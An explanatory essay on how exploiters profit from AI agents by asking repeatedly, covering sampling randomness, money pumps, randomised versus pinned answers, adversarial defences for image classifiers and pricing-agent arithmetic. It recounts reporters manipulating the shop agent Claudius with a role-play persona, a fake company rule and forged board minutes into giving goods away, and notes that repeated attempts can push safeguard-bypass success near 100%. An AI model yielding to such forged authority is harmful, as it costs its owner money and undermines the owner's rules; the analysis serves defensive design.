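# Deterministic answers or deliberate randomness: how AI agents can protect themselves against exploiters

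## How can someone profit from an AI agent by asking it many times?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act on someone's behalf. It might buy and sell goods, haggle over a price, approve refunds or decide who gets access to a file. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Some people and programs that deal with an agent want things its owner would rather not give. An *exploiter* is anyone who deals with an agent to profit from flaws in how it chooses.

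Exploiters can ask software the same question again and again, which they mostly can't do with people. They can wait for a good answer if the answers vary, or learn the answer and plan around it if it never changes. The owner therefore has to decide how much randomness the agent should have, which first requires understanding where the randomness comes from.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model does not compute a sentence directly. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

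pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is *sampling*. The number T is the *temperature*, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose.

Suppose an agent's decision is a single token, "yes" or "no", and the score for "no" is higher by 3. At a temperature of 1, the agent answers "yes" about 4.7% of the time. At a temperature of 2 that rises to about 18%, and at 0.5 it drops to about 0.25%. The chance of "yes" approaches zero as the temperature does, and when the temperature is set to exactly zero, software generally picks the top-scoring token every time.

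Real agents are more complicated because they often write pages of reasoning before they answer. A different token early on can change everything after it, so the chance of a "yes" depends on the whole run, not on any one token. In both cases, an answer that the program samples anew each time is a *fresh draw*, and its odds, like the 4.7%, come from training rather than from a strategic choice.

### Copies without memory

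Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and ordinary use does not change them. In any given run, the only other information the model has is the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Each new conversation starts with a new window, so the model has no record of earlier conversations unless the developer has stored something from them and adds it to the window.

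Someone who gets a refusal can close the conversation, open another and ask again, and the agent will be in the same state as before the first attempt. Discarding one draw and asking again for a new one is a *redraw*. A human shopkeeper would remember the earlier attempts and become wary. The computing for a short exchange costs little, and when the agent is a shop's chatbot, the shop pays for it.

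Copies of an agent can also run at the same time. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had agents haggle over real belongings for 69 of its employees, and it ran the entire market four times in parallel from the same set of interviews. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 in one run and $38 in another. The seller's agent ran on a stronger model in the first case, so the two prices aren't a clean example of one agent giving different answers. Still, the parallel runs made it possible to compare prices for the same sale, which an ordinary flea market doesn't allow.

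Many developers give their agents memory, but it tends to be patchy. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial, a model nicknamed Claudius ran a small office shop and kept notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. One customer questioned the point of a 25% employee discount when 99% of the customers were employees. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

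### The money pump

Philosophers and economists have a standard account of how someone's way of choosing can be exploited. Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a version set in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige is worth more to them than $500 in salary. But the $1,000 difference between A and C outweighs the difference in prestige, so the candidate prefers C to A.

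The dean charges the candidate $20 to swap contract A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

Someone can use a *money pump* on an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent pays a small fee at each swap and ends up with the item it started with and less money. The argument first appeared in a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, as Levy (2014) notes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*.

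A candidate who knows that all three offers are coming can avoid being exploited by reasoning backwards from the last. At the third offer, the candidate would pay to get A back, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A minus a fee. The candidate prefers C to that, so they take the first swap, refuse the second and keep C, without having paid for anything they could have had for free.

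Gustafsson grants this and builds a pump that works anyway. The dean now starts by offering to let the candidate keep A for a small fee, with no further offers. If the candidate declines, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if the candidate declines that too, C in exchange for A. The candidate would accept C at the last offer, so the second offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The first offer is then in effect a choice between paying the fee to keep A and ending up with B, and the candidate pays the fee. The candidate could have kept A for free by declining all three offers.

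Gustafsson asks whether cyclic preferences are irrational, so it matters that the victim knows the whole set-up in advance (losing money to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality). This condition matters much less to the owner of an AI agent, who loses the money either way. An agent that starts each conversation with no record of earlier swaps is close to an ideal victim for the simple pump, because it can't notice that it is going round in a circle.

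*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested 23 language models for cyclic preferences by giving them forced choices between pairs of outcomes. The rate of cycles fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest. That low rate offers some reassurance, but an exploiter can choose which goods to offer. A hundred items make 161,700 possible trios, so even a 1% rate would give the exploiter more than 1,600 cycles to use.

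*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether the remaining inconsistencies are only sampling noise around one coherent ranking. If they were, the choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Every model on every dataset in the study violated this condition by more than noise around a single ranking could explain.

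The two results are more compatible than they seem. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 60% of the time breaks the condition, but its majority choices contain no cycle. So outright cycles are probably rare in large models, although the models' preferences are less consistent than a single ranking would be.

An exploiter may not need cyclic preferences to run a money pump, because randomness in the agent's choices can be enough. Suppose an agent has a coherent ranking and refuses a bad swap 95 times in 100. If the exploiter loses nothing when refused, it can repeat the offer until the agent accepts, then do the same with the swap back.

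### A shopkeeper that reporters emptied

The best-documented losses so far have involved more persuasion than this. In late 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a startup that builds AI-run businesses, lent the AI agent Claudius to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. According to an article by the journalist Joanna Stern, which To Vima also carried, the agent stuck to its rules with a handful of her colleagues in the chat, but then nearly 70 journalists joined.

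One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. After they had exchanged more than 140 messages, Claudius gave in and declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. A second reporter then cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and Claudius set all prices to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic put in a newer model with a second AI as its manager. This worked until Long came back with forged board minutes that suspended "all for-profit vending activities", and the two AIs made everything free again.

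Claudius could see the conversation and each message built on the ones before, so these were not strictly redraws. Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected that the amount of text in the context window contributed to the problem by making it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals and rules. The model also had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. As with redrawing, though, Long could fail dozens of times, lose only an evening, and still succeed if the agent slipped once.

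Supervision by a second copy of the same model helped less than one might hope. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) report on the second phase of the trial in its offices, discounts fell by about 80% after the AI manager arrived, but the manager still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic attributed this partly to the two agents sharing an underlying model and therefore the same blind spots.

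Newer agents are harder to fool. When about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break an Andon Labs purchasing agent in 2026, it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. However, it lost track of several orders when many requests arrived at once.

How well an owner is protected seems to depend heavily on the model. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine models on 6,156 shopping runs with an obviously fake deal on offer. The models took the deal in 37% of runs overall, but Claude Opus never took it. Because the 37% figure pools all nine models, it doesn't show how often any one model changed its answer from run to run, which is what an exploiter who can ask repeatedly would most like to know.

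There is less evidence from real shops. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British firm's chatbot to raise its discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which was cancelled. The story is based on a social media post.

### Two defences and two kinds of loss

An owner can guard against repeated asking by *pinning* the agent's answers, which means either fixing them in advance or storing the first reply and returning it whenever the same question is asked again. The exploiter then gains nothing from a second request. But the exploiter can also learn a pinned answer, sometimes from a single query, and prepare for it.

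Or the owner can randomise on purpose, choosing odds to suit the situation instead of keeping the odds that training produced. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over rules that each specify one action for every situation. Even an exploiter who knows the odds can't tell what the agent will do next. But an exploiter who can discard a draw and ask for another doesn't need to predict it, because they can keep asking until they get a good one.

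Which of these failures matters more depends on what kind of loss the agent is exposed to.

Some losses are *mistakes*. Forged minutes do not entitle a reporter to free snacks, whatever the reporter expects the shopkeeper to do. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes another mistake from tests, in which an agent whose user wanted to spend $500 on a phone bought one for $900. When one answer is right, being unpredictable doesn't help, because any chance of giving another answer is a chance of being wrong.

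Other losses come from being *outguessed*. If a building has two doors and its only guard always watches the front, a thief can use the back. Always watching the back fails in the same way. The right choice depends on what the thief expects, so unpredictability is valuable in itself here.

Haggling has some of this problem too. In the $65 sale of the folding bike, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference. That habit is sensible with a stranger, but a buyer who knows the seller's agent always does it could open at $35 and bring the price down to $55. The seller's agent also faces questions with a clear right answer, such as whether to sell the bike for less than the owner would accept. One negotiation can involve both kinds of loss, and a defence against one may make the other worse.

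### The pricing agent

We can put numbers on this with a made-up agent much simpler than Claudius. It trades one kind of item, which anyone can buy or sell elsewhere for $10. When a caller requests a quote, the agent draws a random price between $9 and $11, with every price equally likely. The caller then chooses whether to buy or sell one item at that price. The agent's owner must decide separately whether callers may also drop a quote and request a new one.

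## What does an exploiter gain when every answer is a fresh draw?

Suppose a fresh answer is exploitable with probability p. It might be a refund that the rules forbid, or a price far below the market. One answer is safe with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, meaning that one answer has no effect on the next, N answers in a row are all safe with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. So the exploiter gets at least one exploitable answer with probability

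1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 5% and N = 20, this comes to 64%. Even though the agent is right 95% of the time, an exploiter has better than even odds of success within 14 attempts and a 95% chance within 59.

Making the agent more reliable helps. For the agent whose score for "no" was 3 higher than its score for "yes", an exploiter needs 15 attempts at a temperature of 1 for a better than even chance of a "yes". At a temperature of 0.5, they need about 280, which would slow down a person typing much more than a program.

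### How well the formula fits real agents

The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. That is roughly true when the same question is put repeatedly to an agent without memory, but p can vary enormously between questions. Suppose half of all requests never succeed and the other half succeed on 10% of attempts. The average is still 5%, but an exploiter who picks a request at random and tries it 20 times has only a 44% chance of at least one success, rather than 64%. An exploiter who knows which requests can succeed has an 88% chance with the same number of attempts.

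Tests of agents on ordinary work show the same unevenness. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 independent attempts at each of a set of tasks on a computer's command line. A small model, Tmax-9B, solved about 55% of one set on a single attempt. If every task had carried that same 55% chance, 32 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The model solved 84%, so some tasks must have been nearly hopeless for it, while others just needed a few more tries. (The 84% also beat the 73% that a much stronger model, GLM-5.2, managed on one attempt.)

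Those attempts were honest and aimed at success, but an exploiter often hopes the agent will fail. The relevant measure is then how many tasks the agent gets right on every attempt. *Bank-World* (2026) ran eight fresh attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, OpenAI's Sol passed 20 tasks at least once but only eight every time. For every model tested, results varied between attempts on at least 11 of the 25 tasks. Most of these failures would probably profit nobody, so the numbers are more like an upper limit on what an exploiter could use than an estimate of it.

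Stronger models' results also vary between attempts. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of agents that build software by looking at the screen, GPT-6 Astra solved 18 of 29 game tasks at least once in three attempts. It solved ten of those every time and the other eight only once or twice.

Safeguards follow a similar pattern. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single attempt to get around them often fails, but the success rate can climb to nearly 100% over many attempts. The paper cites earlier findings that this climb can follow a power law, which is slower than the basic formula predicts. Variation in p across questions is enough to produce a power law. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of questions with no successful attempt after N tries would be 1/(N + 1), whereas with a single fixed p it would shrink by the same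 factor at each attempt. Testing each question once doesn't show a developer how the success rate grows with repeated attempts.

### The pricing agent

Unlike a refund decision, which is yes or no, a price can be wrong by different amounts. The pricing agent's quotes for a $10 item range from $9 to $11 and average $10. A customer who has already decided to buy and takes the first quote neither gains nor loses in the long run.

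Now suppose an exploiter opens N conversations, gets one quote in each and buys at the lowest. N random points cut the $2 range into N + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, so the lowest quote averages 2/(N + 1) dollars above $9. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, used the same result to study shoppers who compare sellers. By symmetry, the highest of N quotes averages 2/(N + 1) dollars below $11. An exploiter who buys at the lowest of N quotes and sells at the highest of another N therefore makes, on average,

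[11 − 2/(N + 1)] − [9 + 2/(N + 1)] = 2(N − 1)/(N + 1)

dollars per round trip. That is nothing at N = 1, $1 at N = 3 and $1.60 at N = 9. The gain can never pass $2, and each extra quote adds less than the one before. Stigler noted that these diminishing returns hold whatever the distribution of prices.

The agent has no bias, yet its owner steadily loses money because the exploiter chooses which of the agent's errors to trade on. The exploiter doesn't need to know what the item is worth.

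Someone who does know can wait to see the quotes before deciding whether to buy or sell, then trade once at the quote furthest from $10. Each quote's distance from $10 is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1, so the largest of N distances averages N/(N + 1) dollars. The average profit is therefore 50 cents at N = 1, 75 cents at N = 3 and 90 cents at N = 9. The exploiter makes 50 cents even without a redraw because the agent lets the caller choose the side of the trade.

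Redraws matter most when the number of trades is limited. If the agent will trade without limit, an informed exploiter has no reason to discard a quote. Trading on all nine earns $4.50 on average, compared with 90 cents for trading on the best one alone. But if each customer gets one trade, or each order one refund, the exploiter will want to save it for the best draw.

How the errors are distributed matters as well as their average size. Another agent might quote exactly $10 except that once in 200 times, on average, it drops the zero and quotes $1. Its average error is only 4.5 cents, which an owner might well ignore, but someone who keeps asking will get the item for $1 after an average of 200 quotes.

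### When does the exploiter stop?

So far asking has been free. Suppose instead that each attempt costs the exploiter c, in fees, time or the risk of losing an account. (A 1% chance per attempt of losing an account worth $200 adds $2 to c.)

Suppose a yes-or-no request is worth V to the exploiter, each attempt costs c, and the agent wrongly grants the request with probability p. Each attempt is then worth pV − c on average. If that is positive, an exploiter who knows p should keep asking until an attempt succeeds, because a refusal doesn't change the odds or cost of the next one. They will spend c/p on average. For a $100 refund that the agent wrongly grants 5% of the time, the exploiter profits on average if each attempt costs less than $5.

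With prices, the exploiter does reach a point where the current quote is good enough. Say they want to buy and hold a quote of x dollars from the pricing agent. The next quote is lower with probability (x − 9)/2, and when it is lower, it is lower by (x − 9)/2 dollars on average. One more quote therefore saves (x − 9)²/4 dollars on average. The exploiter should stop once this is no more than c, which means accepting any price up to

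9 + 2√c

When each quote costs a cent, the cut-off is $9.20. One quote in ten is that low, so the exploiter asks about ten times, paying $9.10 on average for the item and 10 cents for the quotes, which is 80 cents less than the market price. The cut-off, which economists call a reservation price, doesn't change as the search goes on, so the exploiter never needs to return to a rejected quote. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, proved that a rule of this type is also optimal when the sources differ in their odds and fees, as several shops' agents would.

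If each quote costs 25 cents, the cut-off rises to $10 and an exploiter who sets out to buy no longer beats the market. An exploiter who decides whether to buy or sell after seeing the quote makes 50 cents per quote on average, so they won't give up until the cost reaches 50 cents, or 5% of the item's price. If the owner imposes that cost as a fee, honest customers pay it too.

Real exploiters seldom know the odds in advance. Adam (1999) showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* that reservation prices remain optimal for many ways of learning the odds during the search. In the yes-or-no case, learning makes the exploiter more likely to quit. Suppose they start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n refusals in a row, their estimate of the chance of success is 1/(n + 2). With $100 at stake and a cost of $1 per attempt, they give up after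 98 refusals. An agent with p = 5% would hold out that long less than 1% of the time, but one with p = 0.25% would do so about 78% of the time. If attempts cost money, reliability therefore also protects the owner by making exploiters more likely to give up before they succeed, an effect the basic formula leaves out.

### The argument over image classifiers

Computer scientists were arguing about random defences for image classifiers, programs that label pictures, years before there were shopping agents to exploit. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person wouldn't notice.

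Many researchers thought randomness would help. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence that randomly resizes each picture and pads its edges before classifying it, so the attacker can't know which of 12,528 patterns is coming. One attack that cut a classifier's accuracy to 0% left it at 96.9% with this defence, although the attacker in that test didn't know about the defence. Combined with another method, the defence came second out of 107 teams in a 2017 competition. Xie and colleagues reported the average accuracy over three runs, but an attacker allowed three tries would care about the worst of the three.

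In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treated attack and defence as a game and argued that some randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) showed that for mixing classifiers to help, the attacker must be able to fool each one separately, but not all of them with the same altered picture. In one of their examples, no straight-line classifier gets its error rate under attack below 1/3, but choosing between two of them by coin toss lowers it to 1/4. They also proved that when there are only two possible labels, some deterministic classifier does better still, though it may be of a more complicated kind. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) later showed that this need not hold with more labels.

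The 2023 analysis measures the average error per attempt and explicitly excludes attackers who get N attempts. But if a coin toss between two classifiers halves the attacker's chance on a given picture from 100% to 50%, an attacker who gets ten attempts still succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time.

Other researchers doubted that the randomness did much even against a single attempt. Attackers had already beaten Xie's defence by averaging over many random patterns, using 30,000 gradient computations (each finds which small changes to the picture would do the most damage). In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) beat it with only 200 computations and no averaging. Across five random defences, their simpler attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time.

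Gao and colleagues also found a trade-off in defences with more randomness. Random changes to a picture make the classifier less accurate, so developers train it to tolerate them. The better it tolerates them, the less they disrupt an attack. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that randomness can hinder an attacker who knows little about the defence and can make few queries. An owner whose agent answers anyone for free can't count on that protection, because attackers can make many queries.

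### The Nag Factor

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who submits the same picture over and over and needs only one wrong label. They call this problem the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They also built a version that resets the random seed (the starting number from which a computer generates its noise) before each picture, so the same picture always gets the same noise and label. On standard test pictures, the share that the randomised version labelled correctly every time kept falling as the number of attempts grew, while the fixed-seed version's share stayed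 level. This held at every setting they tried, including the 100 noisy copies per vote that the defence's designers had used.

Lucas and colleagues express the result as an inequality, pᴺ ≤ q, where p is the chance that the randomised version labels a picture correctly, pᴺ is its chance of doing so N times in a row, and q is the accuracy of the fixed-seed version. The inequality holds on average over pictures, but not for every picture. If the randomised version gets each of 1,000 pictures right 90% of the time, then after ten attempts per picture it will have labelled about 349 correctly every time. The fixed-seed version gets about 900 right however often anyone asks, and the other 100 or so wrong every time. The inequality fails for those 100, because q is zero and pᴺ is above zero.

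So the fixed seed is much better for an owner whose attackers each care about one particular picture. But an attacker who can use any picture may prefer the fixed seed, because once they find one of the 100 bad pictures, it works on every attempt instead of one in ten.

Lucas and colleagues then tested a different kind of attacker, who uses gradients to tailor the picture to the defence. The target was a diffusion defence, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a generative model to clean it up. Accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed seed and 83% when the defence alternated between two seeds. Three seeds did as well as fresh noise. They concluded that most of the protection came from the cleaning, which is deterministic. That seems a fair reading of the 67%, but the randomness also helped, since fixing the noise lowered accuracy by 21 points and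 adding a second seed recovered 16 of them.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later argued that randomness is the main source of this defence's strength, because the defence loses most of its robustness when the attacker knows all the random numbers in advance. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) measured a drop from 71.9% with fresh noise to 23.7% with fixed noise that the attacker could prepare for. The alterations that worked best against one noise pattern had little in common with those that worked best against another. Liu and Wei also cite evaluations that put the original defence at only about 46% even with fresh noise, so the 88% was probably far too high.

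It is hard to measure how well a random defence works. According to *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), testing one with a single draw gives unreliable results. When the study retested altered pictures from an earlier attack, the defence did substantially better than in the original results. One possible reason is that an attack that checks its progress as it runs can stop at a lucky draw and record a success.

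The two kinds of attacker explain much of the disagreement. One keeps resubmitting the same picture in the hope of a wrong label. Each picture has only one right label, so fresh noise helps this attacker by giving every attempt a new chance of error. The other can build a picture to defeat the noise if they know which pattern is coming, and since no pattern is the right one, the defender doesn't have to stick to one.

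## What does pinning an agent's answers stop, and what does it expose?

An owner can pin an agent's answers in several ways to stop redraws, but none pins everything, and an exploiter will look for the gaps.

### Always taking the likeliest token

At a temperature of zero (*greedy decoding*), the agent that wrongly said "yes" 4.7% of the time always says "no". But if "yes" scores slightly higher than "no" for a forged invoice, an agent that used to refuse that invoice almost half the time now always accepts it.

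Answers at temperature zero still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, attributes most of this variation to how servers group requests. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The lab added the same eight numbers in different orders and got 102 different totals. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

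These differences are tiny, so they change a greedy answer only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities change between different batch sizes and different GPUs, the chips that run most models. The changes were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Greedy decoding therefore repeats clear refusals reliably, but an exploiter can resend a request that was narrowly refused at a busier hour, when a different batch size might change the answer.

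Long reasoning makes this worse because it contains many points where two tokens are almost equally likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a small rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of a reasoning model's chain of thought, and sometimes its answer. Running the arithmetic at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit removes most of the problem, but needs more memory and computing.

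### Fixing the seed

An owner can also keep the temperature above zero and fix the random seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the program divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities, generates a number in that range, and picks the token whose share contains it. The same seed produces the same numbers, so the program picks the same tokens if the probabilities haven't changed.

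If the program restarts from the same seed for each request, every request gets the same random number, which can skew decisions that take a single token. Suppose the agent answers "yes" whenever the number is below the chance of a "yes". If the number is 0.6, the agent refuses every request whose chance is below 60%. If the number is 0.02, it grants every request whose chance is above 2%, including those it would normally refuse 95% of the time. The effect is weaker when the agent reasons at length first, because each request then gets something closer to its own fixed random draw.

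Owners who rent a model through a commercial service have limited control. Hydari and Iqbal (July 2026) note that some services offer seed-like settings but may describe the result as best-effort, because the systems behind the service can change. They add that a seed usually can't remove the effects of batching on these services. An owner who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can control the seed, the software and the hardware.

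### Making the arithmetic repeatable

To keep batching from changing a model's answers, Thinking Machines Lab rewrites the low-level routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Only three kinds of operation in a standard language model need this change. According to a forum thread on the lab's post, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the modified software produced one unique answer, but a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

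Others have since worked on reducing the overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, which checks the output, and redoes it if necessary, only for requests that need to be repeatable. The overhead is therefore roughly proportional to those requests' share of the traffic. A shop could use this for refund decisions but not for small talk.

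Perfectly repeatable arithmetic guarantees the same output only for the same input, and an agent's input includes much more than the caller's message. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memories, live databases, web pages and the time of day as other inputs. The answer can also change if a tool fails or the company that provides the model updates it.

Some of this variation is desirable, since a refund agent should change its answer once the missing parcel arrives. But a caller who can change something the agent reads, such as the delivery note on an order, may get another random draw without changing the request.

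### Storing the answers

Storing the first reply and reusing it avoids the model's variability, but the owner has to decide what counts as the same request. The simplest method is to match the exact text. This works with any model, and neither batching nor a model update can change a stored answer.

Storing answers is also easy to get around, because adding a comma makes a new request. The owner must also decide what counts as the same request. If the match covers the whole input, including the time and the caller's history, the same input hardly ever occurs twice. If it covers only the message, the agent can return an out-of-date answer, such as offering to sell at a stored price of $10 after the market price has risen to $12. The owner can delete stored answers every hour, but then every caller gets a new random answer every hour.

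A more flexible version matches requests by meaning. A program turns each request into a list of numbers, with similar lists for requests that have similar meanings. If a new request is close enough to an old one, the agent returns the old answer. The owner sets how close the two must be. If the limit is too strict, a reworded request still gets a newly drawn answer. If it is too loose, a request to return an unopened phone and a request to return an opened one may share an answer, so an exploiter can ask about the unopened phone first and then get the same "yes" for the opened one.

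A third option is for the agent to extract the relevant facts, such as the item, the order number and the reason for the return, and store its answer under those. Adding a comma to the request then makes no difference. But if a language model extracts the facts, the result can vary with the wording, and the exploiter can try different wordings to change it.

### The argument over determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic output is the wrong goal. They say a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and that reducing it to one answer per question hides what it can do and how it can fail. A single greedy run can miss dangerous outputs that would appear in one sample out of many. They also warn that determinism makes an exploit "reliably reproducible" once someone has found it.

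The experiments tested 17 models on four standard tests of language understanding, with the questions reworded in three ways, including deliberately confusing ones. The measure was each model's average accuracy on the reworded questions divided by its accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding and between 0.85 and 0.91 with sampling. For DeepSeek, it was 0.76–0.81 with greedy decoding and 0.85–0.93 with sampling.

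However, the sampled answer in this comparison was a majority vote of ten samples, while the greedy answer came from a single run. Voting reduces randomness. Suppose an agent says "yes" to a forbidden refund 4.7% of the time. If it draws ten answers and requires at least six to be "yes", the chance of wrongly granting the refund falls to about two in a million. The experiment is therefore better evidence for voting than for variable answers, and an owner could store the result of the vote.

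It also shows why greedy decoding may pin the wrong answer. The likeliest token at each step needn't lead to the likeliest answer overall, because many different lines of reasoning can end in the same place. A vote counts them all. (If the agent is wrong more often than right on some question, voting makes it wrong nearly every time.)

Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic runs are indispensable for debugging, and Thinking Machines Lab calls reproducibility "a bedrock of scientific progress". Reproducibility also helps an agent's owner. If a customer disputes a refund, the owner can rerun the request and see what happened. After a repair, the owner can check that the old trick no longer works. If the agent's answers varied randomly, it might pass that check by luck.

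The two sides are partly talking about different things. The owner can sample thousands of answers before launch to find rare failures, then run a pinned agent. The pinned agent will still have failures that depend on how a question is worded. Claude's greedy ratio of about 0.8 means it lost around a fifth of its accuracy when the questions were rephrased. Many of the models in the study are now old, and newer ones may well be steadier.

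### The pricing agent with pinned quotes

Suppose the owner pins the pricing agent's quote by drawing one price between $9 and $11 and giving it to everyone. An exploiter who doesn't know what the item is worth can then only buy and sell at the same price, so the round trip earns nothing, however often they ask. When the agent drew a fresh price for each quote, they earned $1.60 on average by taking the best of nine quotes on each side.

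Someone who knows that the item is worth $10 still makes money, because the pinned quote is off by 50 cents on average, the same as a single fresh draw, and they choose whether to buy or sell. Asking again doesn't help them, though asking about something else might.

Say the owner sells M similar items worth $10 each, and pins a separate random quote for each one. An exploiter who checks them all finds that the worst quote is off by

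M/(M + 1)

dollars on average. That is 90 cents for nine items and 99 cents for 99. The formula is the same as the one for N fresh draws, so each item is another lottery ticket. If the agent pins quotes by exact text, each rewording of a request for one item is a ticket as well.

Pinning even saves the exploiter some work. Suppose they want to make 100 trades at an average profit of 90 cents. With fresh draws, they could accept any quote that is at least 80 cents off. One in five quotes will be, so they would need about 500 quotes. With pinned quotes, they need to check only nine items, because they can reuse the worst quote for every trade. Limiting trades per item would help, as would checking regularly for sudden increases in demand for particular items.

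Rewording also makes the round trip possible again. If two wordings for the same item have separate quotes, the exploiter can buy with one and sell with the other. The gap between two random quotes averages 67 cents. With M wordings, the gap between the lowest and highest quotes averages 2(M − 1)/(M + 1) dollars, which is what the exploiter earned from fresh draws. Now they can collect it on every round trip until someone changes the quotes.

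Real quotes for two wordings of one request would usually be closer than this, since the agent is pricing the same item both times. If the wording can move the price by at most 10 cents in either direction, the exploiter can earn at most 20 cents per round trip, however many wordings they try. So an owner can estimate this loss before launch by rewording a few hundred requests and measuring how far apart the quotes are.

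### Pinned preference cycles

One lap of the dean's money pump cost the candidate $60. An agent with cyclic preferences and pinned answers pays that on every lap, so ten laps cost it $600. Randomness would slow the dean down only a little. If the agent accepted each swap 60% of the time, the dean would need to make five offers per lap, on average, instead of three.

How the owner pins the answers affects how many cycles there are. Take an agent with a coherent ranking that gives the wrong answer about any pair of items 5% of the time. Greedy decoding on a one-token choice would always give the more likely answer, which here is the right one, so there would be no cycles. But suppose the owner stores the agent's first reply about each pair. For a given trio of items, the chance that the three stored replies form a cycle is

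0.95² × 0.05 + 0.05² × 0.95 = 4.75%

Over the 161,700 trios in a hundred items, that comes to about 7,700 stored cycles on average. If the agent is indifferent between the items, each reply is a coin toss and a quarter of trios form a cycle.

The owner can avoid this by pinning one price or rank for each item and working out every swap from that list. Even if some prices are wrong, they can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

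### Chess programs that lost the same game twice

An exploiter who knows what an agent will do can also plan several moves ahead, which helps more in a negotiation or a game than in a single refund request. People have done this against computer opponents for decades.

A chess program usually starts from an opening book, a stored collection of opening moves, and calculates its own moves once the book runs out. In the late 1990s, the program Crafty played more than 20,000 games a year on internet chess servers. According to its developer, Hyatt, human opponents liked to find a weak line in the book that Crafty followed repeatedly, then play it over and over.

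Crafty didn't have to be fully deterministic for its opponents to exploit it, but many chess programs of the time nearly were. Ban (1998) wrote in *What to do against a learner* that programs played "more or less in a deterministic manner" after leaving their opening books, especially under fixed time limits. Another program could therefore remember a game it had won and win again by repeating its moves.

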